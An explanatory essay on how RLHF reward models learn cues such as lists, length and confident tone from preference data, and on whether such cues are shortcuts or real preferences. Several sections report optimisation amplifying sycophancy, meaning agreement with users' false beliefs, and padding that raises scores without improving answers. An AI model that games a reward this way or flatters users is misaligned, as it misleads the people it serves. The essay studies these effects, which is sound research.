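# When a Feature Correlated with Human Preference Is a Shortcut and When It Is a Real Preference

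## How a reward model picks up a cue from people's choices

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on examples in which people chose between two answers, and use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. For mathematics and code, where a computer can check the result, developers now often use that check instead of a reward model. Reward models matter most where no such check exists, as with advice, explanation and tone.

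A cue is an observable feature of an answer that may influence a reward model's score or a person's choice, such as length, list formatting, a confident tone or agreement with the user. Researchers often call it a bias when a reward model scores an answer higher because of a cue. But people sometimes have good reasons to want a list or a longer answer, and then it is unclear what the model has got wrong.

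Lambert prints two answers to a question about how to sleep better. One is a single plain sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a quiet, dark room. The other has headings, a numbered list of things to do tonight and a bulleted list of daily habits. Suppose that people comparing such answers pick the list more often than not, and that a reward model trained on their choices then scores lists higher. The model has reproduced people's choices, as it was trained to do, but it will also favor lists everywhere, including in answers whose reasoning needs connected prose. It is hard to say whether this is an error without knowing how a choice becomes a score.

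### From choices to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. The label carries no reason. To turn many such pairs into a scoring rule, developers usually take an existing language model and fit it with a small final layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to choices:

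P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50 percent. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88 percent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

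For each pair of answers, the developers compute a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores well below. They then adjust the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty. Using any feature of the text that helps predict which answer raters chose reduces the penalty, whether raters value the feature itself, it tends to accompany something they value, or it sways them without their noticing.

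### A preference for lists, in numbers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models are trained on. When only one answer in a pair was a list, the list was labelled as preferred 65.5 percent of the time.

A reward model whose only information about an answer is whether it is a list would add a fixed score, w, for lists. When both answers are lists, or neither is, the difference in scores is zero for any w, so those pairs have no effect on w. In the mixed pairs, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted rate of choosing the list, σ(w), equals the observed rate of 0.655. This gives w = ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, which corresponds to odds of 1.9 to 1 in favour of the list.

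A real reward model reads the whole answer, so the credit it gives to lists can be quite different from 0.64. If lists tend to win because they are more complete, and the model can detect completeness, it will give some of the credit to completeness instead. The credit also depends on how the choices are averaged. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that when the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's choices exactly, the average score gap between answers with a cue and answers without it equals the average log-odds that the answer with the cue wins. This average can favour the opposite side from the overall win rate. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of pair, and lists win 60 percent of the time in nine of them and 1 percent of the time in the tenth. The overall win rate is about 54 percent, so a model that saw only whether an answer had a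 list would slightly favour lists. But the average log-odds are about −0.09, because the strongly negative log-odds in the tenth kind outweigh the slightly positive log-odds in the other nine.

It is also unclear whose preferences the 65.5 percent reflects. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels as human, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), who assembled the collection, report in *Skywork-Reward* that human annotators labelled only 13,930 of its original 81,973 pairs, about 17 percent. GPT-4 labelled another 8,504, and ArmoRM, itself a reward model, labelled the remaining 59,539. Nearly half of the human-labelled pairs come from a safety dataset in which a rule decided the winner, favouring refusal for harmful requests and compliance for harmless ones. The arithmetic holds for any source of labels, but with these labels the figure is weak evidence about what people prefer.

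Better evidence on that point comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined 49,865 of these votes and found lists in 38.8 percent of the preferred answers and 31.7 percent of the rejected ones. So answers with lists fare somewhat better with people.

### From a mild tendency to a rule

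Developers use the score in two main ways. They can train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, or they can leave the model unchanged, sample several answers to each prompt and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N. Both methods turn a small gap in scores into a large change in behaviour.

Training usually aims to raise the score while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Shapira and colleagues use the known solution to this problem, in which the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × score) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here β is the strength of the optimisation, which is larger when the penalty is weaker. A score gap of 0.64 therefore multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.64β).

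If a model starts out writing lists half the time and only the list flag affects the score, it ends up writing lists 65.5 percent of the time at β = 1, exactly the rate in the labels. The share rises to 78 percent at β = 2, 96 percent at β = 5 and 99.8 percent at β = 10. Best-of-N needs only a few candidates to reach a similar share. With the same model and score, it selects an answer without a list only when none of the N candidates has one, which for eight candidates happens once in 256 draws. Because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, a labelling preference of 51 percent would give the same result as one of 65.5 percent.

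Whether a model that always writes lists serves its raters badly depends on what produced the 65.5 percent preference for lists. Raters may slightly prefer lists on every question, in which case a list is the better choice each time. Or lists may have improved the answers to about two thirds of the questions and made the rest worse, in which case always writing lists is wrong about a third of the time. A score that depends only on whether a response contains a list cannot distinguish these cases. A good reward model could, by giving lists credit on some prompts and not on others, but only if the training pairs include enough examples of both kinds for it to learn the difference.

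The analysis by Shapira and colleagues covers any cue that an answer either has or lacks. When β is small, optimisation changes the share of answers with the cue by roughly β × p(1 − p) × gap, where p is the starting share and the gap is the average score of answers with the cue minus that of answers without it. The share therefore changes little if the original model almost never uses the cue, and it falls if the gap is negative. They tested this on sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt they scored 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones with public reward models, and the agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Increasing N in best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

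With real reward models, the effect on lists is clear but much smaller than in the list-only calculation, because many other features also affect the score and training stops short of the ideal solution. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by first removing every answer with a list or bold text from a training set of preference pairs. A reward model trained on this set scored the list version higher in 51 percent of 200 test pairs that differed only in list formatting. They then added training pairs in which the list version always won. Adding 0.14 percent, on the order of a hundred pairs, raised the rate to 71.5 percent, and adding 0.7 percent raised it to 77.5 percent. Doubling the larger amount added only two more points.

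These examples were unusually effective because the two answers differed only in format and the labels were consistent. Ordinary preference data is noisier, so the same number of ordinary pairs would presumably have a weaker effect. Still, a small number of examples was enough to instil the preference, and its effects carried over into the language models. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model trained on both list and bold-text pairs to train a language model that had put lists in 27 percent of its answers. That share rose to between 45 and 56 percent, depending on the training method. The increase was largest when the model repeatedly generated new answers, had them scored and trained on the results. In a different model, best-of-N with 256 candidates per prompt raised the share from an already high 57 percent to 64 percent.

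Zhang and colleagues argue that even if raters' taste for certain formats is a real preference rather than a mistake, it can cause trouble in training, because a language model can change its layout far more easily than it can improve its content. Optimisation will therefore tend to change the layout first.

### What the choices leave open

Ordinary preference data establishes only a correlation between lists and choices, meaning that answers with lists win more often. It doesn't establish that the same answer would win more often if someone reformatted it as a list, or that lists should influence choices at all.

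Lambert's two answers about sleep show why a correlation between a cue and people's choices doesn't establish that the cue caused them. The formatted answer also contains more advice: it recommends morning light, suggests what to do when lying awake and mentions when to see a clinician. Someone who picks it may not care about the list. To isolate the layout, researchers build a counterfactual pair, two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, only in the cue. In the matched pairs of Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo favoured the list about 76 percent of the time, with ties counted as half, so the formatting itself affected that judge's choices. ArmoRM favoured it only 50.5 percent of the time, yet ArmoRM supplied most of the labels in the Skywork collection, where lists won 65.5 percent of the mixed pairs. The comparison is only suggestive, because the prompts were different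 and other labellers contributed, but some of those wins were probably due to other differences between the answers.

Even proof that the list format caused people's choices would not settle whether a list deserves its advantage. It might win because numbered steps are easier to follow at bedtime or because it looks more thorough than it is, and the labels would be the same in both cases. Lambert, drawing on work in development economics, connects the problem to Hume's guillotine, the principle that no "ought" follows from an "is". A record of what people chose does not by itself show what an assistant ought to give them.

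Calling a cue a shortcut therefore means claiming that the reward model rewards it more than the true reward supports. This assumes that there is a true reward, written R, which the model is supposed to track. A reference standard is the judgement or measurement used in place of R, and there are four main candidates.

- **People's own choices.** The model is wrong about lists if it favours them more strongly than people do when they compare the same answers.
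- **Expert judgement.** The model is wrong if it favours a list where qualified judges, working from stated criteria, find the answer no better for it.
- **Reflective preference.** The model is wrong if it favours a list that the reader would not choose when informed, unhurried and aware of the pull of the layout.
- **Task outcome.** The model is wrong if it favours a list that leaves readers no better at what they set out to do, which in Lambert's example is to sleep.

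The verdicts can differ. A reader could choose the numbered list and still prefer it after an hour's thought, but their sleep might not improve.

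## What researchers mean by a spurious correlation

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other and the two are related only by coincidence or because a third variable affects both. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give this as the textbook meaning in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use the example of chocolate and Nobel prizes. Countries that eat more chocolate per person have more laureates, probably because wealth raises both.

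This definition does not fit the complaint about lists. Suppose a researcher reformats an answer about sleep as a list, and raters then choose it more often. The list format caused the increase, so the correlation between lists and choices is not spurious by the statistical definition, even if the raters chose foolishly.

The definition works better for image classifiers, because their labels are meant to record facts. A classifier that learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them is making a mistake, because a cow in a desert is still a cow. In preference data the label records a choice, and a list can change the choice without changing how good the answer is. Calling a list spurious when it doesn't make an answer better would repair the definition, but it requires a view of what makes an answer better, which is the true reward R again.

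*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) compares two technical meanings. Gardner and colleagues (2021) proposed that any single feature of a text, such as a word, is spuriously correlated with the label if it helps predict the label by itself, because context can reverse the effect of any word. Under the causal meaning, a feature is spurious if changing it would leave the label the same. Eisenstein responds to Gardner and colleagues with the example of restaurant reviews by people who like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review, so both are spurious under the first definition. Only "pizza" is spurious under the second, because replacing it with another subject usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

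Neither meaning settles whether lists are a shortcut or a real preference. Under the first, lists are spurious merely because people choose responses with lists more often than not, and so is nearly every other feature that predicts a choice. Under the second, lists are not spurious if reformatting a response changes what people choose. Eisenstein also shows that a feature can affect the label without predicting it on average. For example, people might choose responses with lists exactly half the time because lists improve instructions and spoil arguments. A reward model that ignored lists would then score both incorrectly.

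### Four grounds for the label

Machine learning researchers seldom use the causal definition. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) reviewed 287 papers and counted only 12, or 4 percent, under that definition. They selected 271 of the papers from a database search for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", which returned 713 papers with at least one citation and a free copy. The other 16 were much-cited works from bibliographies. They developed their coding scheme from 65 of the 287 papers, then applied it to the rest.

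Far more papers relied on one or more of four other grounds. Bell and Wang counted 126 papers (44 percent) that appealed to generalisability, 104 (36 percent) to relevance, 80 (28 percent) to harmfulness and 53 (18 percent) to human-likeness. Most of the examples they quote involve classifying images or text, where there is usually a right answer. For a reward model, the four grounds conflict on whether lists, a confident tone and thoroughness count as spurious.

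**Relevance** means that a model should use only features that matter to the task, so whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on how someone describes the task. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph of an angler holding up a fish, which a well-known image collection labels "tench". The angler counts as irrelevant only because the collection has a label for tench and none for anglers. Similarly, if the task is to give accurate information about sleep, thoroughness is relevant but list formatting and a confident tone are not. List formatting also becomes relevant if the task is to help a tired person follow the advice at bedtime.

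Relevance can also depend on context. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, contrast a director's name in a film review with the word "not". Changing the name doesn't change the sentiment. Removing "not" often reverses it, although adding "not" to a sentence does not reliably produce any particular label. They separately measure the probability that a label would change without the feature (necessity) and the probability that adding the feature would produce the label (sufficiency). Researchers often call both the name and "not" spurious because neither is sufficient, but a reader who ignores "not" will misunderstand the sentence. When Joshi and colleagues removed features like "not" from a model's internal representation, its performance fell significantly. A list is probably more like "not" than like a director's name, since what it adds depends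 on the question.

**Generalisability**, the most common ground, means that a correlation should continue to hold in new data. The correlation between lists and preference might hold on another chat website but fail on a voice assistant that reads answers aloud. The correlation with thoroughness might also fail, if paid raters reward detail that someone reading on a phone would skip. The correlation with a confident tone could generalise best of the three. If people everywhere find confident answers convincing, a confident tone will keep predicting their choices in every new sample, however often the confident answers are wrong. Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely specify which new data they have in mind. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so without some choice of data every correlation would be spurious.

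On the ground of **human-likeness**, a model should use the correlations that a person would use. This excludes very little when the training data are people's own choices, because raters may well have used all three cues. It excludes more if the reward model relies on a cue more heavily than people do, or if "a person" means someone more careful than the average rater. Imitation is also probably not always the aim, since, as Bell and Wang point out, developers often want systems that avoid human errors. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), who built the *Spawrious* set of dog pictures to test whether classifiers rely on backgrounds, accept that people use context too. They call a feature harmful only when it is enough to trigger a prediction with the object itself absent. The equivalent for a reward model would be preferring a list that contains no useful advice.

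Judged by **harmfulness**, a confident tone is the worst of the three cues, because a confident wrong answer about a drug dose can injure someone. Lists seldom hurt anyone, and thoroughness does so mainly when the question is dangerous. A correlation can be harmful even when it is real and stable. Bell and Wang give the example of online abuse, which often targets minority groups, so posts mentioning those groups are more likely to be abusive. A filter that uses this correlation will also remove innocent posts by and about members of those groups.

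A confident tone can meet the criteria of generalisability and human-likeness but fail those of relevance and harm, while thoroughness may fail only generalisability. If researchers call a cue spurious without saying which criterion it fails, it is hard to know what evidence would change their minds.

### Spurious relative to a true reward

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, state a definition that makes the dependence on R explicit. They begin with a list of measurable features, such as length, confidence and formatting, and a fixed collection of prompts and answers. A feature φ is spurious with respect to R if

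E[R | prompt, other features, φ] is the same for every value of φ.

Here E means the expected, or average, value. The formula means that once the prompt and the other features are known, learning φ does not change how good one expects the answer to be. If it does, the feature is "structurally relevant".

To see how the choice of R affects the result, take a collection of answers to the question about sleeping better, all of the same length, some written as lists and some as prose. Suppose that 80 percent of the answers in each format are correct, with a correct answer scoring 1 and an incorrect one 0. Suppose also that ease of reading runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.9 for lists and 0.6 for prose, and that within each format correct answers are no easier to read than incorrect ones. The numbers are invented, but the definition then gives these results:

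| What R measures | Other features held fixed | Expected R for a list | Expected R for prose | Status of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Length | 0.80 | 0.80 | Spurious |
| Correctness plus ease of reading | Length | 1.70 | 1.40 | Relevant |
| Correctness plus ease of reading | Length, and ease of reading at 0.75 | 1.55 | 1.55 | Spurious |

The first and second rows have the same answers and lists. Only R differs, which makes the list spurious in the first row and relevant in the second.

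In the third row, R still includes ease of reading, but the researcher also measures ease of reading and holds it fixed. The lists in this collection are easier to read, but among answers that are equally easy to read, the list format adds nothing, so it becomes spurious again. Lamparth and colleagues' causal definition has the same consequence, because it counts a feature as spurious if it affects R only through other listed features. A researcher who reports that formatting is spurious should therefore say what R was and which other features the analysis held fixed.

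Whether a feature is relevant also depends on the collection of answers. If 85 percent of the lists but only 75 percent of the prose answers were correct, the list format would be relevant even if R measured only correctness, because seeing a list would raise the expected score. Another model's answers might show no such difference. The definition also requires a collection in which each feature can vary while the others stay fixed, and language does not always allow this. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a very short answer cannot contain many exclamation marks. Similarly, a ten-item list has a minimum length.

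Length is one of the features that developers most often try to remove from reward models, but Lamparth and colleagues note that it is partly informative, since longer answers can be more comprehensive. Their definition therefore generally classifies length as relevant. Their theorem and experiments, however, concern what happens after developers remove a cue, so there they treat a feature as spurious once someone has decided to target it. This is a reasonable way to study removal, but it means that the developer's decision, rather than a measurement, classifies the feature as spurious.

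### Spurious because it ignores the prompt

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* (short for "robust reward model"), propose a definition that seems to avoid the question of what R contains. They divide the influences on a choice into a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and the two answers, and an artefact, which depends on the answers alone. Their examples of artefacts include length, bold type, bullet points and stock phrases. In their view, a good reward model ignores the artefact.

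They turn this into a training method by pairing prompts with answers written for other prompts and labelling the new pairs by rule. An answer written for the prompt beats one written for a different prompt. Two answers written for other prompts tie, and two written for the prompt keep their original label. This is meant to stop a reward model from scoring well without using the prompt. If the longer answer won 80 percent of the original comparisons, a model could reach 80 percent accuracy on them by counting words, but counting words would not help when the long answer is about something else.

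The approach works well on a cue that is known not to improve answers. Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers in the training data, so they knew the phrase did not make any answer better. They then used reward models to pick the best of 8 or 64 candidates, some of which had the phrase. The ordinary reward model picked answers with the phrase more often than the robust one did.

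For other cues, the definition can class real preferences as artefacts and shortcuts as contextual signal. Readers may want clarity on every prompt, but by this definition it is an artefact because they can often judge it without seeing the prompt. Some factual errors also count as artefacts. For example, a reader can tell from the answer alone that coffee at bedtime doesn't help people sleep. Flattery can depend closely on the prompt, as when an answer praises the particular poem a user has just shared or agrees with the user's mistaken belief. Both kinds of flattery count as contextual signal, and under the labelling rules a flattering answer to the right prompt beats any answer to a different one.

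Length and lists fall somewhere between a shortcut and a real preference. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note that the ideal level of conciseness depends on the task, since a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing. Anyone can measure an answer's length without the prompt, but judging whether that length is right requires the prompt. A reward model that ignores length loses information it needs. Kim and colleagues also worry that the method may suppress variation in style without separating wordiness from quality.

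The labelling rules may not remove the artefact either. Since pairs of on-topic answers keep their original labels, a reward model could fit all the data by ranking on-topic answers above off-topic ones and favouring lists among the on-topic answers. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that their method removes the artefact's effect on the label, but Lamparth and colleagues observe that the proof assumes its causal diagram is correct. The proof also relies on the rule that an answer written for another prompt loses.

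### What preference data cannot settle

Part of the difficulty is finding out which features influence choices at all. Liu and colleagues show that ordinary training data do not always reveal whether an artefact has any effect. If the artefact A always equals kS, where S is the contextual signal and k is a constant, then a score of bS predicts exactly the same choices as a score of (b − k)S + A. The artefact has its own weight only in the second score, but no number of comparisons would distinguish the two.

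A strong correlation can cause trouble even when it isn't perfect, and perfect correlation is rare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated separately for truthfulness and instruction-following, in which the two ratings have a correlation of 0.63. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, used it to label pairs of answers, and trained reward models on sets of pairs with different degrees of correlation between the ratings. On new pairs in which the correlation was negative, accuracy was 64.5 percent for models trained on uncorrelated ratings and 57.8 percent for models trained with a correlation of 0.9. On test pairs that resembled the training pairs, accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent, so an ordinary test would not have revealed most of the problem.

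It also matters who writes the prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask specialised questions and also like technical answers. If these experts supply most of the specialised questions, researchers cannot tell from their choices whether jargon suits the question or only the person asking it.

Better data can solve these problems, at least in principle. Researchers can assign prompts to raters at random and build counterfactual pairs. But even an exact measure of a list's effect on choices would leave open whether the list belongs in R, and the Bradley-Terry formula shows why. Write D for the amount by which an answer's cues sway raters beyond what the answer is worth. Then

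log-odds of choosing A over B = [R(A) − R(B)] + [D(A) − D(B)]

A reward model trained on people's choices learns only the sum R + D, where R is how much people value a response and D is the effect of features that mislead them. If people tend to choose responses with lists, the model cannot tell whether they value lists (R) or are misled by them (D). Both explanations fit any set of choices equally well, so more comparisons of the same kind cannot show which is right.

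Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that behaviour does not divide uniquely into what an agent wants and how well it pursues it. Observing the agent in more situations does not solve the problem, and neither does choosing the simplest explanation, because some simple explanations are badly wrong about what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative" assumptions, which observations alone do not supply. For lists, this would be an assumption about when a rater has made a mistake.

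Researchers regularly make such assumptions, and some say so. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a common test in which a researcher changes a text property that "an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant" and checks that the model's prediction stays the same. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports that irrelevant features can greatly increase the chance of learning the wrong reward, and suggests asking people, where possible, which features are irrelevant. Eisenstein argues that no definition of spuriousness is meaningful without knowledge of the subject.

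Sometimes the assumption is part of the measurement. Kim and colleagues diagnose length bias when a reward model prefers the longer of two answers with the same content. They treat the content as the same if both answers convey the same meaning, even if they differ in tone, redundancy or structure. This definition excludes structure from quality. Someone who thinks numbered steps make advice easier to follow would reject it, and might judge the model's preference for a longer, numbered answer to be correct. To settle the disagreement, they would need some standard other than the raters' choices, such as whether readers of the numbered version follow more of the advice.

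## Evidence of quality, part of quality, or influence on the judge

Length, lists and a confident tone can each be an evidential, constitutive or distorting cue. An evidential cue has no value in itself but tends to accompany something of value. A constitutive cue is part of what makes the answer good for the reader. A distorting cue changes the judge's opinion of an answer without changing or indicating its quality. Two people can agree that a list made raters choose an answer and still disagree about whether it should have, often because they disagree about which kind of cue it was.

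| Cue | Evidential | Constitutive | Distorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A writer who knows more often has more to say | The reader wants a full account | Padding makes a thin answer look thorough |
| List | Separate items often mean several distinct suggestions | Steps are easier to follow one at a time | Bullet points make vague advice look organised |
| Confident tone | A careful source sounds sure when it is probably right | The reader needs a clear recommendation | A wrong answer sounds right |

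One way to separate the roles is to imagine a reader who has already checked all the advice in an answer about sleep. An evidential cue gives this reader no new information, because they already know directly what it used to indicate. A constitutive cue matters as much as before, because correct advice can still be easy or hard to follow at midnight. The reader would want to discount a distorting cue.

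A single list can be evidence of quality, part of quality, and an influence on the judge at the same time. It may be there because the answer contains six separate suggestions, it may help a tired person follow them, and it may make the sixth look better supported than it is.

The role of a cue also depends on who writes the answers. If writers use lists only when they have several things to say, a list is evidence of content. Once a language model has learned to put everything in a list, the format is no longer evidence of content, and a judge who still rewards it is making a mistake.

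### The lens model

Psychologists have a framework for this kind of problem. In the 1950s Egon Brunswik proposed the lens model, in which a person judges something hidden, such as whether a job candidate will succeed, by looking at cues that are visible. Kenneth Hammond and others gave the model a statistical form in 1964. As Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, describe it, researchers fit two equations to the same cues X₁, X₂ and so on:

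judgement = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + error

quality = v₁X₁ + v₂X₂ + … + error

Here b is the weight the judge gives to a cue, and v is the cue's validity, or how much it indicates about quality once the other cues are known. On this account, a judge is biased about a cue when b and v differ. A judge can therefore give length a large weight without bias if length is equally informative, but even a small weight is a bias if length indicates nothing about quality.

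*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives examples of judges relying on a poor cue and of judges failing to use valid ones. People trying to tell human writing from AI writing often take first-person pronouns as a sign of a human author, although this is a poor guide. In Laubrock's tests on German texts, simple classifiers based on word patterns separated human from AI writing well, so valid cues were available. But when Laubrock asked language models who had written each text, their answers often ranked the texts in the wrong direction.

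The two equations also show what limits a judge's accuracy. Apart from a usually small term for whatever the linear equations miss,

achievement = matching × predictability × consistency

Achievement is the correlation between judgement and quality. Matching is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations, so it is high when the judge's weights resemble the validities. Predictability is how well the cues could predict quality if someone used them perfectly, and consistency is how steadily the judge applies their weights.

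Karelaia and Hogarth collected these statistics for 259 judgement tasks from 78 works (249 tasks in the journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment*, 2008). The averages were 0.55 for achievement, 0.81 for matching, 0.79 for predictability and 0.80 for consistency. These averages are rough, because *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and similar problems.

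Some of the findings suggest that chatbot answers are hard to judge. Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues but 0.71 in tasks with more than three, and it was also lower when the cues were correlated with one another. Chatbot answers have many cues, and some of them, such as length, lists and headings, tend to occur together. People improved most when researchers told them how the cues related to the quality they were judging. Telling them only whether each judgement was right showed no clear benefit, and people who rate chatbot answers often don't get even that feedback.

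Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, apply the lens model to people's ratings of chatbot answers and treat informativeness as something readers infer from the text. Other researchers replace the quality equation with a second judge. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), for instance, compares the weights that organisations and language models give to the same cues. Such a comparison can show that two judges give length similar weight, but both may be overrating it.

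### Length in numbers

Suppose that the true value of an answer is its content, C, and that its length, L, has no value. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5 because answers with better content tend to be longer. A reward model can measure length exactly, but it has only a noisy reading of content, S, which equals C plus random error with a variance of 1.

The best linear prediction of value from these two cues has the form aS + bL. Its errors must be uncorrelated with both S and L, since otherwise different weights would predict better. This gives two equations:

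2a + 0.5b = 1

0.5a + b = 0.5

The solution is a = 0.43 and b = 0.29. Lamparth and colleagues use the same least-squares method to measure how strongly a reward model relies on each feature. (Training on choices between pairs of answers could change the size of both weights, but in this example their ratio would stay at 3 to 2.)

So the best predictor gives length a substantial weight even though length has no value in itself. Length is evidence of quality because, among answers with the same estimated content quality, the longer ones have better content on average. The weight depends on how noisy the model's estimate of content quality is. With a quarter of the noise variance, the weight would fall to 0.13, and with no noise it would be zero.

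This reward model is unbiased by the lens model's definition, because its weight on length equals length's validity. But if someone lengthens an answer by one standard deviation without changing the content, the score rises by 0.29 even though the answer is no better. Training a language model on this score therefore rewards padding. As the language model pads its answers, length stops tracking content in them and loses its validity. The reward model still gives length the same weight, so it becomes biased even though neither it nor the raters have changed.

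Under Lamparth and colleagues' definition, length is spurious here if the analysis holds the content itself fixed, and relevant if it holds only the noisy reading fixed.

Now suppose people do value length a little, so the true value is C + 0.2L. The right-hand sides of the equations become 1.1 and 0.7. The weight on the content reading stays at 0.43, and the weight on length rises to 0.49. Alternatively, suppose length is worthless but raters overrate long answers by the same 0.2L. Their votes again follow C + 0.2L, so the reward model learns the same weights.

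| Role of length | True value | What the votes follow | Weight the model learns | Weight the true value supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | C | C | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Evidence, and valued by readers | C + 0.2L | C + 0.2L | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Evidence, and overrated by raters | C | C + 0.2L | 0.49 | 0.29 |

If half of the extra 0.2 were a real preference and half an error, the learned weight would still be 0.49, made up of 0.29 for evidence, 0.10 for value and 0.10 for distortion. Collecting more votes would make the estimate of 0.49 more precise but would not show how it divides among the three.

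The error is also hard to notice in an ordinary accuracy test, even one that uses the true value. Suppose that length has no value in itself and that all the quantities follow normal distributions. When comparing two random answers, a model with the correct weight on length picks the better one 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for a model with the inflated weight of 0.49 and 75 percent for one that ignores length. A benchmark would therefore rank the biased model above the one that ignores length. The difference would show up in training, where one standard deviation of padding would raise the biased model's score by 0.49 and leave the other model's score unchanged.

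### Is a preference for length a preference for information?

In practice, nobody knows the true value of an answer's content, so researchers have looked for a quantity that explains why judges prefer longer answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an answer's perceived quality is the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability is the probability that a judge will accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse, and the paper treats it as independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, and it grows with length. On this account, length affects a judgement mainly by adding information.

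They tested this by having GPT-4 compare its ordinary answers to 805 instructions with versions they had altered in one respect. Pasting the same answer three times tripled the length without adding information, and the longer version won less than half the time. Answers they made biased, illogical or full of unrelated detail also lost to the ordinary ones, despite similar information mass. Asking for more detail raised both information mass and the share of wins, while asking for brevity lowered both.

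People's choices followed the same pattern. Twenty-five researchers and professionals from the technology industry compared the altered answers with the ordinary ones, and chose the detailed version 62 percent of the time and the concise version only 11 percent. The figures for GPT-4 as judge were 66 and 16 percent. Ten public reward models also gave their highest average scores to the detailed answers and their lowest to the concise ones.

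These results rule out the crudest explanation, that judges count words. They give weaker support to the claim that judges want information. A request for detail changes length and information together, so the higher win rate could come from either. Pasting an answer three times adds length without adding information, but the defect is so obvious that a judge who likes length might still reject it, so subtler padding would be a better test.

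The two-part theory is also difficult to refute. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers in five ranges of length and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. The win rate rose from 21 percent for answers of about 150 words to 71 percent for answers of about 700, then fell to 67 percent at about 900. Information mass rose at every step, including the last. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to lower desirability, for example because very long answers are less consistent. That may be true, but if desirability means whatever makes a judge accept an answer, it can explain almost any result that information mass does not.

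*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports something closer to the missing test. Five language models judged 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Soumik considered a tie the correct verdict for these pairs. Llama 3.3 chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one by 44 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24. GPT-4o was roughly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer. In another 25 pairs, one answer was cut off before the end, and all five judges chose the complete one at least 88 percent of the time.

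All five judges therefore favoured length when it added missing content, and three of them also favoured it when it apparently added none. A preference for information explains the first result, but it explains the second only if the expansions added explanations that Soumik did not count. For those three judges, length seems to be partly evidence of quality and partly something that distorts their judgment.

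A test with school mathematics questions shows how a reward model can judge by length instead of quality. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave reward models a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length, and one older model did no better than chance at preferring the correct one. When they lengthened the correct solution from an average of 171 words to 477, the same model usually preferred it, though it was no more correct than before. Several newer reward models made the opposite error, sometimes preferring a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Developers had curated these models' training data to remove the preference for length, and the models had apparently learned to penalize length instead.

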